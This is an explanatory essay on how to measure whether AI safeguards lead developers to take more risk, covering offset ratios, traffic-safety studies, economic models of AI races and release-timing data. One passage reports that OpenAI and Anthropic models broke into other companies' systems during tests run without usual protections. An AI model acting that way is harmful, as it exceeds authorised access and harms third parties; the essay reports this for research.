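# How to measure whether AI safety measures change the risks developers take

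## What risk compensation is and how AI developers decide on releases

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk once something makes an activity safer. Economists also call it offsetting behaviour, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, whose 1975 study of American car-safety rules made it famous. Much of the research concerns road traffic, but AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, may also compensate when they add safeguards. A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure to lower the risk from a model. After adding one, a developer might release more dangerous models, release them sooner, or test them less.

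Studded tyres are a simple example of risk compensation. In the 1970s, Rumar and colleagues measured how fast Swedish cars took a curve, without the drivers' knowledge. Cars with studded tyres, which grip better, went faster than cars without them. But the higher speed did not use up all of the extra grip, so the cars with studs were still less likely to skid. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Evans, 1991) lists this result among two dozen comparisons between the change in safety that engineers would expect and the change that followed.

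On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, when Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reported on talk of an industry-wide pause. The safeguards may simply have made a planned release safer, or they may have led OpenAI to release a model it would otherwise have kept back and left the public at more risk than before.

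### The direct effect and the offset ratio

The direct effect of a safety measure is the change in risk it would bring if nobody changed their behaviour. Engineers can sometimes estimate it without watching anyone drive, for instance by working out how much a new guardrail lowers a driver's chance of dying on impact. The offset ratio is the share of the direct effect that changed behaviour cancels:

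offset ratio = 1 − (actual reduction in risk ÷ direct effect)

Suppose a device should cut road deaths by 20% in a country with 1,000 deaths a year, so its direct effect is 200 fewer deaths. If deaths fall by only 12%, to 880, changed behaviour has cancelled 80 of those 200, so the offset ratio is 0.4. A ratio of 0 means no compensation, 1 means the measure achieved nothing, and anything above 1 means it raised risk. The ratio can also fall below 0 if people become more careful.

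Evans writes the same relation with a feedback parameter, *f*, which is the offset ratio with its sign reversed, so the actual change equals (1 + *f*) times the expected one. Evans also objected to the term "risk compensation" because it names an explanation before anyone has shown that the explanation is right. The objection is fair, since an offset ratio of 0.4 means that 40% of the expected safety gain did not occur but doesn't explain why.

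The offset ratio can be calculated directly from an experiment by Evans and Herman. They put drivers in a stationary car at a crossing and asked how late the drivers would pull out in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters could switch the car between strong and weak acceleration. Strong acceleration gave drivers an extra safety margin of 0.50 seconds, and they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, so the offset ratio measured in seconds was 0.74. The ratio in crashes could well differ, because half a second matters more when the gap is already tight.

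Other measures land elsewhere on the scale. For compulsory seat belts Evans puts the ratio between about −0.2 and 0.1, so close to zero. Painted pedestrian crossings came out above 1 in a study by Herms, who counted 177 pedestrians hit at 400 marked crossings over five years and 31 at 400 unmarked ones. More people used the marked crossings, but even allowing for that, cars hit them about twice as often. (This assumes that the town had not painted its most dangerous crossings first.)

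In these results, drivers tend to respond to changes they can notice while driving, such as those to brakes, grip and headlights. They respond little to changes that only affect the odds of surviving a crash, and Evans found no measurable response to changes that road users cannot see, such as beams inside car doors. AI developers build and test their own safeguards, so they know about them in detail. If the same pattern holds for AI developers, they should respond to their safeguards more as drivers respond to new tyres than as drivers respond to hidden beams.

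### Partial compensation, complete compensation and homeostasis

People who argue about risk compensation often defend different claims. The mildest is that compensation is partial, with an offset ratio between 0 and 1. Ordinary self-interest is enough to produce this, because a safer car lets a driver go faster for the same danger, and the driver takes some of the gain as speed and the rest as safety. David Henderson, an economist writing for Econlib, compares it to the law of demand, which says that people buy more of a thing when its price falls but doesn't imply that they spend more on it in total. Henderson also describes slowing from at least 65 miles an hour to 55 while his daughter had her seat belt off to reach a book.

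Complete compensation means an offset ratio of 1, and Peltzman's study found a ratio close to this. A finding of complete compensation applies to the particular measures and place studied, and may not hold for other measures.

Risk homeostasis is a much larger claim. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, the psychologist Gerald Wilde (1982) argued that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk a population is willing to accept. According to this theory, people drive more dangerously when roads become safer and more carefully when roads become more dangerous, until risk returns to the level they accept. Every safety measure would therefore have an offset ratio of 1 in the long run, unless it changed that level.

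Wilde's evidence included countries that switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, a published debate among Wilde, Robertson and Pless, sets out the argument that drivers were very cautious at first and accidents fell, but the gain disappeared once drivers learned that the new arrangement was less dangerous than they had feared. This pattern fits homeostasis, but it fits equally well with the more modest idea that people take care when they are unsure of a danger.

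Evans compared homeostasis to belief in a flat earth. The theory predicts an offset ratio of 1 everywhere, and he pointed out that most measured ratios are not 1, which is enough to refute it. The long-run record also counts against it. The American road death rate per mile was more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988, and no reasonable conversion from miles to hours of driving removes that difference. John Adams, in *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, was more sympathetic but conceded that nobody can test the theory, because nobody can measure a target level of risk.

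Hoyes and colleagues, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, reported some support for the theory from a simulator, where drivers more than made up for a change in risk on certain behaviours. But drivers in a simulator cannot be killed, and overcompensating on a few behaviours does not show that the total accident rate stays constant. A study of AI developers therefore has to estimate the offset ratio rather than assume it is 1 or 0.

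### How a model gets from training to release

A developer first trains a frontier model to predict enormous amounts of text, then uses reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the process after training into three stages. During research, the company keeps the model in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. During internal deployment, the developer uses the model for its own work while testing and monitoring how it behaves. The last stage is external deployment, when the developer releases the model to the public and adds protections against misuse by customers.

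Developers take risks well before release, so a researcher who looked only at release dates would miss decisions made during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models, which it used to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

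A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards must be in place at which level of capability. These levels are called capability thresholds, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. For cyberattacks, OpenAI describes the Critical level as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a stated goal. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. The matching safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous requests and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the protections.

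These policies make release conditional on safeguards, so a developer that adds a safeguard and then releases a more capable model is doing what its framework describes. Some change in behaviour is therefore planned, but how much of the safety gain it offsets is an open question.

The company's leadership makes the final decision. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises the leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The leadership can reject that advice. A committee of the board oversees major releases and, according to OpenAI (2025), can delay them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's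 governance. The board and the trust must also approve the decision only if it relies heavily on a marginal risk argument, which holds that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger from other developers' models.

Anthropic explains its decisions in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. They also cover some models that are only used internally. The reports include the company's reasons for proceeding, which the older reports on individual models did not, as GovAI points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Outside rules are also starting to apply. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices line up with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice.

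Developers also consider what their competitors do. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to keeping its own risks acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that commitment from the current version, reasoning that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful will set the pace of development. OpenAI has similarly kept the option to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported in 2025.

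### Why more risk after a safeguard proves nothing by itself

To determine how the Astra safeguards changed OpenAI's behaviour, we would need to know what OpenAI would have done without them. Nobody can observe this counterfactual. If OpenAI would have launched Astra on the same day anyway, there was no compensation, and the public got the full benefit of the safeguards. If it would have held Astra back for another year, the safeguards brought the release forward. If it would have launched in early August, building the safeguards delayed the release. The public record of August and September is consistent with all three possibilities.

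The period before the measure is often a poor substitute for the counterfactual, even though it is the obvious choice. After a Nigerian state made motorcycle helmets compulsory, recorded deaths over two years rose from 5 to 18, and the death rate per registered motorcycle rose by 171%. Taken at face value, these figures imply an offset ratio far above 1. Evans doubted this result because the authorities may have become better at recording deaths, and because much larger studies of helmet laws had found no similar effect.

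Comparing people who have a safety device with people who lack one has a different problem, which is that the two groups may already differ in their taste for risk. German insurers found that cars with anti-lock brakes crashed more often than similar cars without them. The brakes may have made drivers reckless, but reckless drivers may also have been more likely to buy the brakes. Taste for risk is a confounder here, meaning a factor that affects both the safety measure and the behaviour under study, and so can mimic an effect or hide one. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, a study of Israeli police records, tried to account for this by using parking tickets as a sign of a general readiness to break rules. Cars with safety systems collected more speeding tickets overall, but when the researchers split the data by parking tickets, the link held only for cars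 that had them. They concluded that drivers who are prone to violations adapt more to safety systems. However, parking tickets may also reflect how much people drive, and people who drive more have more chances to speed.

For AI developers, the most serious confounder is capability. A more capable model is more dangerous to release and also crosses thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, so safeguards and dangerous releases will rise together even if no developer compensates. Company upheaval can also confound a study. In the same month that OpenAI slowed Astra, it dissolved the team responsible for monitoring catastrophic risks and moved its duties elsewhere while preparing for a stock market listing, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Any change in the company's appetite for risk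 that autumn could have come from that upheaval.

Even a developer's behaviour can be hard to interpret. In 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews, which the company attributed to automation. If automated tests catch as many problems in less time, OpenAI did not take more risk. If they catch fewer, it may have used a safety improvement to move faster, or it may have been hurrying because its rivals were.

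Averages can also mislead because not everyone under a safety measure will compensate, as *Methodological issues in testing the hypothesis of risk compensation* (1997) cautions. A seat-belt law changes nothing for a driver who already wore a belt, and a developer already releasing models as fast as it can cannot speed up in response to a safety measure. With only a handful of developers to study, one or two such companies could bring the average change in behavior close to zero.

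A study needs an identification strategy, meaning a source of variation in the safety measure and the assumptions that allow a researcher to interpret the resulting difference as cause and effect. Evans and Herman had a very good one because they set the car's acceleration themselves and tested the same driver under both settings, so differences between drivers could not explain the shorter gaps. They had to assume only that nothing else changed between series of trials. Outside researchers cannot switch a developer's safeguards on and off like this, so they have to find cases where safeguards differed for some reason unrelated to how dangerous the model was or how much risk the company already wanted to take. Such cases are rare because safety frameworks deliberately tie safeguards to capability.

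## Deciding which effect to estimate

A safeguard can change how capable a model a developer builds, how soon the developer releases it, or how much safety work the developer does itself. A researcher has to choose which of these effects to estimate before looking for cases where safeguards differed. Economic theory helps because it predicts when developers will respond to a safeguard, and how strongly.

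### One developer weighing capability against survival

The economist Philip Trammell devised a simple model of risk compensation with a single AI developer. People outside the company do an amount of safety work, S. The developer sees S and then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. The system either causes a catastrophe that wipes everyone out or turns out to be safe, and the probability of survival is

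P = e^(−C/S)

where e is about 2.718. Survival is certain if C is 0. It becomes less likely as capability rises, but it falls more slowly when outsiders have done more safety work.

The developer's payoff is 0 in a catastrophe and C + k otherwise. (One unit of capability just means whatever adds one unit to this payoff.) The constant k is the value of life without the AI system, measured against the catastrophe, so it is positive for anyone who would rather do without AI than die from it. The expected payoff is

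P(C + k) = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

A little more capability raises the payoff on survival by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S. The developer keeps adding capability until these are equal, which happens when C + k = S. Its best choice is therefore

C = S − k

or no deployment at all if S is smaller than k.

If k = 1 and S = 2, the developer chooses C = 1, and the probability of survival is e^(−1/2), or 61%. Outsiders then double their safety work, which raises S to 4. If the developer left C at 1, survival would rise to 78%. But its best choice is now C = 3, so survival falls to 47%. The direct effect alone would have cut risk by 17 points, but risk rose by 13 points, which gives an offset ratio of about 1.8.

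The developer's choice of C = 3 is rational, because it raises the expected payoff from 0.78 × 2, or 1.56, at C = 1 to 0.47 × 4, or 1.89. The extra capability doubles the reward for success but cuts the chance of success by only about two-fifths.

The result depends on k. If the developer thinks life without AI is as bad as the catastrophe, k is 0 and survival stays at 37% however much safety work outsiders do. That looks like Wilde's risk homeostasis, although nobody in the model aims for a target level of risk. If k is negative, safety work raises survival. Trammell considers a positive k the more usual case and compares it to early aviation. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes than do now.

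### Compensation needs restraint

Flying eventually became much safer, partly because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly. AI developers also face limits, because at any given time more capability costs more money and beyond some point isn't worth it. The table repeats the example, in which S rises from 2 to 4, under different limits on C.

| Highest possible C | Developer's choice of C | Probability of survival | Offset ratio |
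|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1, then 3 | 61%, then 47% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1, then 2 | 61%, then 61% | 1 |
| 1 | 1, then 1 | 61%, then 78% | 0 |

With a limit of 1, the developer was already doing everything it could. Safety concerns were not holding it back, so easing them did not change its behavior, and the safety work had its full effect. The model therefore predicts strong compensation only where safety concerns hold a developer well below what it would otherwise do. A study could test whether a company that has delayed a release over safety responds more to a new safeguard than one that releases each model as soon as it can.

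Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds interactive models of AI competition, came to a similar view using a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which several companies trade safety against performance. Companies at the limit of performance cannot easily take more risk, so safety research may help most when companies care little about safety. Among more careful companies, small improvements can achieve nothing. However, the group thinks an offset ratio above 1 is highly unlikely in practice, because the model produces one only under restrictive assumptions. Trammell's ratio of 1.8 also depends on a particular survival formula and on unlimited capability, so it shows that such ratios are possible but is weak evidence of how common they are.

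People often reply to Trammell that AI developers show hardly any restraint, so safety work cannot make them less cautious. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect so little restraint. In its model, rivals deploy early as if there were no risk of catastrophe, however large that risk is. Trammell agreed that safety concerns were not yet holding developers back much, but expected this to change as systems became more useful and more dangerous.

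The delays of 2026 suggest that it has started to change, since a developer without restraint would not have slowed Astra or paused its largest training run. But we don't know how long OpenAI would have waited without new safeguards, and a safeguard could shorten that wait. Restraint also depends on rivals. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was inclined to support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also preferred that but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. A study should record whether safety concerns were delaying anything at each developer when the safeguard arrived.

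### When outside safety work replaces the developer's own

The developer in Trammell's model does no safety work itself, but real developers do, and they may do less of it when others do more. Economists call this crowding out. Suppose academics publish a free test for dangerous biological knowledge, and a developer then closes the team that was building its own test. The free test has added less protection than it seemed to, even though the developer has not released anything more capable or any sooner.

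*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a law could cause this. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose system, a specialist firm adapts it for a use such as medicine, and the two share the revenue. Safer products earn more, so both invest in safety. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either of them.

A weak minimum can backfire. Suppose each unit of safety in the final product earns 4, which the developer and the specialist split equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Each firm then adds 1 unit, so the product has a safety level of 2 and the developer makes a profit of 3. If the developer added nothing, the specialist would still add only 1 unit, and the developer's profit would fall to 2. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a level of at least 1.8.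 The developer can stop investing, because the specialist has to reach 1.8 anyway. The developer's profit rises to 3.6, the specialist still makes a small profit, and safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

Laufer and colleagues found that this backfiring occurs in a wide range of settings. In their example, setting a minimum only for specialists made the product less safe in two of three industries, while setting minimums for both kinds of firm avoided the problem.

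Crowding out and risk compensation both cancel part of a safety measure's direct effect, so a study that measured only the final risk could not tell them apart. Researchers would also need data on the staff and computing power devoted to safety to detect crowding out, and on capability and release dates to detect risk compensation.

### The argument that safety measures make the eventual failure worse

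Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that safety work could be harmful for another reason. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to help her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher before she falls, so a bystander who cares about her should refuse.

Their argument about AI has four premises. First, a safety failure, meaning an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, will certainly happen at some point. Second, the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be. Third, safety measures raise that expected power. Fourth, we should not do things that we expect to make matters worse. From these premises, they conclude that we should not provide safety measures.

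This argument does not depend on safeguards changing anyone's behavior. If AI keeps improving on schedule and a safeguard only delays the first failure, that failure will involve a more powerful system. Finding no risk compensation would therefore not refute the argument. Data on developers would be relevant only if safeguards also led them to build powerful systems sooner, for example by attracting investment, a possibility the philosophers mention.

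Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies, including the optimistic one that safety can improve faster than danger grows. They answer that safety depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety requires ever more precision while destruction requires none. They add that even if safety and danger stayed balanced on average, a temporary lapse in safety would eventually cause disaster.

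One reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, is that we should look beyond the first failure. If a terrorist is going to destroy a town and a city whatever we do, we should still save the village that comes first, even though the first successful attack will then be bigger. Society might also learn from a serious failure, or might gain enough from AI beforehand to justify the risk. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same reasoning applies to each later failure, that the benefits are speculative, and that no one can be sure a final catastrophe is coming.

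Others would focus on reducing the harm from an accident. The philosophers doubt that such mitigation could keep pace with very powerful AI, but they accept ordinary measures such as antiviral drugs. They also concede that it could be a great idea to make accidents both less likely and less severe, as handles fixed to the rock do for a climber.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that failure is certain. If a safeguard triples the damage from an eventual failure but cuts the chance of failure from 100% to 20%, expected damage falls by 40%. In a discussion of *AI Safety* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that many safety advocates mainly want a pause, which resembles asking the climber to stop. Another observed that developers seem to be rushing ahead even without promising ways to make AI safe, in which case refusing the chalk would not keep the climber near the ground.

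### What rivals change

Competition gives developers another reason to use safety improvements to move faster, because the extra capability may win them the market, but it does not always have this effect.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI. Society can safely handle AI up to some threshold of capability, which rises steadily as safety research progresses. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm is above the threshold. The firms may race at full speed or pace themselves so that capability rises exactly as fast as the threshold.

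Let g be the speed at which the threshold rises, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the rate of disaster above the threshold is a constant λ, lasting pacing is an equilibrium only when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and permanent racing only when λ is at most (1 − g)α. When λ is between these two values, either can happen.

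Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With λ at 1.2, the firms can pace themselves and permanent racing is ruled out. If a safeguard made accidents above the threshold rarer, cutting λ to 0.4, pacing would collapse and the firms would go from no risk to a permanent risk of disaster. But if safety research also sped up, raising g to 0.9, the cutoffs would drop to 0.1 and 0.2 and pacing would survive even with λ at 0.4. If a study pooled research that raises the safe level of capability with safeguards that make reckless development less dangerous, the two opposite effects might cancel out in the average, and the study would find no effect.

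Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three companies. Racing takes them through the most dangerous period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while a common speed rule would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. If they kept racing but each spent a quarter of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, the chance would fall only to 53.6%. Several inputs, including the 75%, come from an illustrative scenario, so these figures are not forecasts. Still, the comparison suggests that researchers should measure speed separately from safety spending. Gan makes the same distinction about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026 and which provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

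The number of competitors matters too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms shift resources from safety to speed as more of them enter the race. Beyond a critical number, firms race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources also has opposite effects on risk above and below the critical number. An offset ratio from a market with three developers may therefore not apply to one with six.

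Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. The effect may also depend on how close the race is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, conclude that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, warn that subsidies for safety-conscious competitors do not reliably improve safety when their rivals are nearly as careful.

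*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also offers a little experimental evidence. Players chose between safe and unsafe development while the researchers varied the maximum risk they faced, and falling behind drove players towards unsafe choices. People in a game have much less at stake than company executives, but a study of developers should still record who was ahead when each safeguard was introduced.

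### When a safeguard works as a licence

Safety frameworks make release conditional on safeguards, so a release soon after a new safeguard is what they are designed to allow. If a researcher counted every such release as risk compensation, even a developer that followed its framework perfectly would look reckless. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing firms show how misleading this could be, because their capability rises whenever safety does, yet their risk stays at zero.

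The offset ratio is undefined when the developer would not have released the model without the safeguard. If the developer's behaviour is held fixed, there is no release to make safer, so the safeguard's direct effect on the risk from release is zero, and calculating the ratio would mean dividing by that zero. A study should instead report residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the safeguard is in place and the developer has responded to it.

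Suppose a model would have a 10% chance per year of enabling a serious attack if its developer released it without safeguards. The limit in the developer's framework is 2%, so the developer withholds the model and the risk from release is zero. The developer then builds a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, concludes that the risk has fallen to 2%, and releases the model. If that conclusion is right, the public faces 2 percentage points more risk than before, all within the framework's limit. If the true risk is 5%, the increase is 5 percentage points, 3 of them above the limit.

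The excess could have arisen in two ways. The developer may have estimated the risk at 5% from its own tests and knowingly taken more risk than its policy allows, or it may have estimated 2% because it overestimated how well its classifier worked. To tell these apart, a researcher needs the risk the framework accepts, the risk the developer believed it was taking, and the actual risk, all of which are hard to get. OpenAI's standard of "sufficiently reduced" risk, for example, is not a number, and a company could gradually accept more risk without changing the wording of its policy. A framework may also permit too much risk, so a release that complies with it could still be a bad decision.

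Mistaken beliefs about safety work can greatly change how much a developer compensates. Suppose Trammell's developer, with k = 1, starts again from S = 2. With accurate beliefs, the offset ratio was 1.8. If safety work rises to 3 but the developer believes it has risen to 4, it chooses C = 3. Survival falls from 61% to 37%, whereas it would have risen to 72% if capability had not changed, so the offset ratio is about 3.2. If safety work rises to 4 but the developer believes it has risen only to 3, it chooses C = 2. Survival stays at 61%, and the ratio is 1.

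Wei Dai's main worry in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) is this kind of overconfidence. Dai divides safety problems into those that company leaders and policymakers can recognise and those they overlook or don't understand. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a system while they can see an unsolved problem, so solving the visible problems brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the hidden ones. On this view, research that exposes hidden problems is much more valuable than research that solves visible ones.

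Many readers doubted the assumption that leaders wait for visible problems to be solved. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". If leaders don't wait, solving visible problems doesn't reduce the time available to solve hidden ones. Dai also acknowledged a counterargument from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that work on visible problems may be a necessary step towards solving the hidden ones. Still, a study could test Dai's argument by checking whether developers speed up after progress on the dangers they test for, while the dangers they don't test for remain.

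Testing needs separate treatment from protective safeguards. An evaluation that uncovers a dangerous ability raises the perceived risk without changing how dangerous the model is, and it may well lead the developer to slow down. A researcher who grouped the two together could therefore underestimate compensation.

### A template for stating the effect

A study can avoid much of this confusion by stating its target in one sentence before it collects any data:

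*The effect of [measure] on [outcome], as decided by [decision-maker], over [period], compared with [alternative].*

The table fills in the template for four kinds of measure.

| Measure | Whose decision | Outcome | Period | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safeguard, such as a misuse classifier | The developer's leadership | Release date and residual misuse risk | The year after the classifier is ready | The same model without the classifier |
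| Published research, such as a free monitoring method | Developers able to use the method | Spending on their own monitoring, and the freedom they give AI agents | Two years from publication | The same developers without the method |
| Voluntary commitment, such as the White House Accord | The companies that signed | Share of computing power spent on making models more capable | The year after signing | The same companies without the accord |
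| Law, such as a requirement for outside audits | Developers covered by the law | Capability and residual risk of models in internal and public use | From the bill's announcement until two years after it takes effect | The same developers without the law |

The period a study covers can change its result, because developers take time to compensate for a safeguard. A developer may need months to train a more capable model after a safeguard makes one acceptable, and until then the safeguard only lowers the risk. A study that stopped after three months could find an offset ratio near 0 for a measure whose ratio later exceeds 1. A study of a law should also cover the time before it takes effect, since developers may rush out a model to avoid the new rules or start complying early.

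The choice of decision-maker matters because several parties can respond to the same safeguard. A developer may add a classifier without changing its release date, while a hospital gives the model access to patient records because of the classifier. A study of the developer's leadership would miss the hospital's response, while a study of total harm would include its effects without showing who was responsible.

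The estimate must also specify what the safeguards are being compared with. "Without the safeguards" is too vague for a case like Astra, because it could mean an unprotected release or a year's delay. Safeguards that lowered the risk compared with an unprotected release may have raised it compared with a delay.

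## Turning release timing, capability thresholds and red-teaming into data

After stating which effect it will estimate, a study needs a record of what developers did, with a row for each model and columns for each decision. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can check. Researchers therefore have to assemble the record from company announcements, press reports, outside evaluators and system cards, the safety reports developers publish with their models.

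### Release timing

The simplest measure of haste is the number of days between the end of a model's training and its public release. But training often has no clear end, because developers keep improving a model after people have started using it. The first day of internal deployment is usually a better starting point, because the model can do damage from then on.

Public release dates are easy to find. Anthropic's *Announcements* page, for example, dates the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to 9 November 2026. Internal release dates are much rarer. Some of the best come from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Brinton notes in *If it's not safe for the public* that METR dated each internal model by when most Anthropic employees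 could use it. This rule misses any earlier use by a small team. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) that METR listed three unreleased models that Anthropic trained between July and October 2026, and one from 2022.

Where internal dates are missing, a researcher can use the day an outside tester first received the model. The developer must have had the model by then, so counting from that day gives the minimum time the developer had it. The table below covers three models. The dates for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that its author compiled with an AI model and spot-checked. The date for Mythos comes from *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on the risks of keeping models in-house.

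| Model | Earliest known date | Public release | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025, when METR received a first version | 7 August 2025 | At least 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026, when Apollo Research received a first version | 5 February 2026 | At least 12 |
| Claude Mythos, first version | 24 February 2026, when Anthropic deployed it internally | None four months later | At least 120 |

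The release delay for Mythos has no end date because Anthropic had not released the model when the essay appeared. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Leaving out censored delays would make developers look hastier than they are, since the longest delays are the most likely to be unfinished. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, can include them.

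Public release dates can badly mislead researchers when a developer takes its risks inside the company. Suppose a developer normally starts using a model internally 30 days after training ends and releases it on day 90. It then installs better monitoring for its AI agents and, trusting the monitoring, starts internal use on the day training ends. The release still happens on day 90, so a researcher with only public dates would find no response to the safeguard, even though internal use before release has grown from 60 days to 90.

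Counting only the days from internal deployment to public release would be even worse here, because the count would rise from 60 to 90 and make the developer look more careful. A study needs separate columns for the days from the end of training to internal deployment and from internal deployment to public release.

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a long wait before release can be dangerous because the developer can meanwhile use the model to build a more capable successor that few outsiders know about. It tentatively recommends against delaying a release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. Brinton goes further and would let companies use only publicly released models for their own AI research.

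The researcher should also record which safeguards were on during internal use, because sixty days of internal use with monitoring may well be safer than ten days without it. Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters that models inside the companies have often had little safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged running models without some of their usual protections in tests where the models broke into other companies' systems.

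### The gap between internal and public models

To count the days before release, a researcher has to match each internal model to a product, which isn't always possible. Most Anthropic staff could use Model 4, the newest on METR's list, by late September 2026. The wait was about six weeks if Model 4 was an early version of the models that Anthropic released on 9 November, but if it was a separate model, it may not have been released yet.

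Comparing the best internal model with the best public model on each day avoids this problem. METR's chart makes this comparison using the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Model 4 scored 178.6, according to 新智元, while the public Claude Opus 5.5 scored 174.5. Brinton calculated the gap for every day from late February to late September and found an average of about 5 points.

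To interpret a gap in points, we need to know how fast scores rise. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two of Anthropic's estimates. If the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, so a 5-point gap equals 5 ÷ 28.8 × 12, or about 2.1 months of progress. If it changed with Claude Opus 4.6, the new rate was 67.4 points a year, and the same gap equals less than a month. METR later estimated that growth since October 2025 had been 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The first estimate implies about the same increase (28.8 ÷ 15.5 ≈ 1.9), so two months is the better guess.

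The AECI measures performance on well-specified tasks, so it gives little direct evidence about danger. The gap also depends on decisions that the developer did not make. *Beware delaying public deployment* attributes the delays of Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 to US government restrictions, and accounting for Fable's temporary withdrawal raises Brinton's average to 5.4 points. The data should therefore record who caused each delay and why.

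Press reports can also lead a researcher to misclassify an event. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on slowing down. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company had postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Training and release are different decisions, so the researcher should code the event from the essay.

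### Changes to safety frameworks

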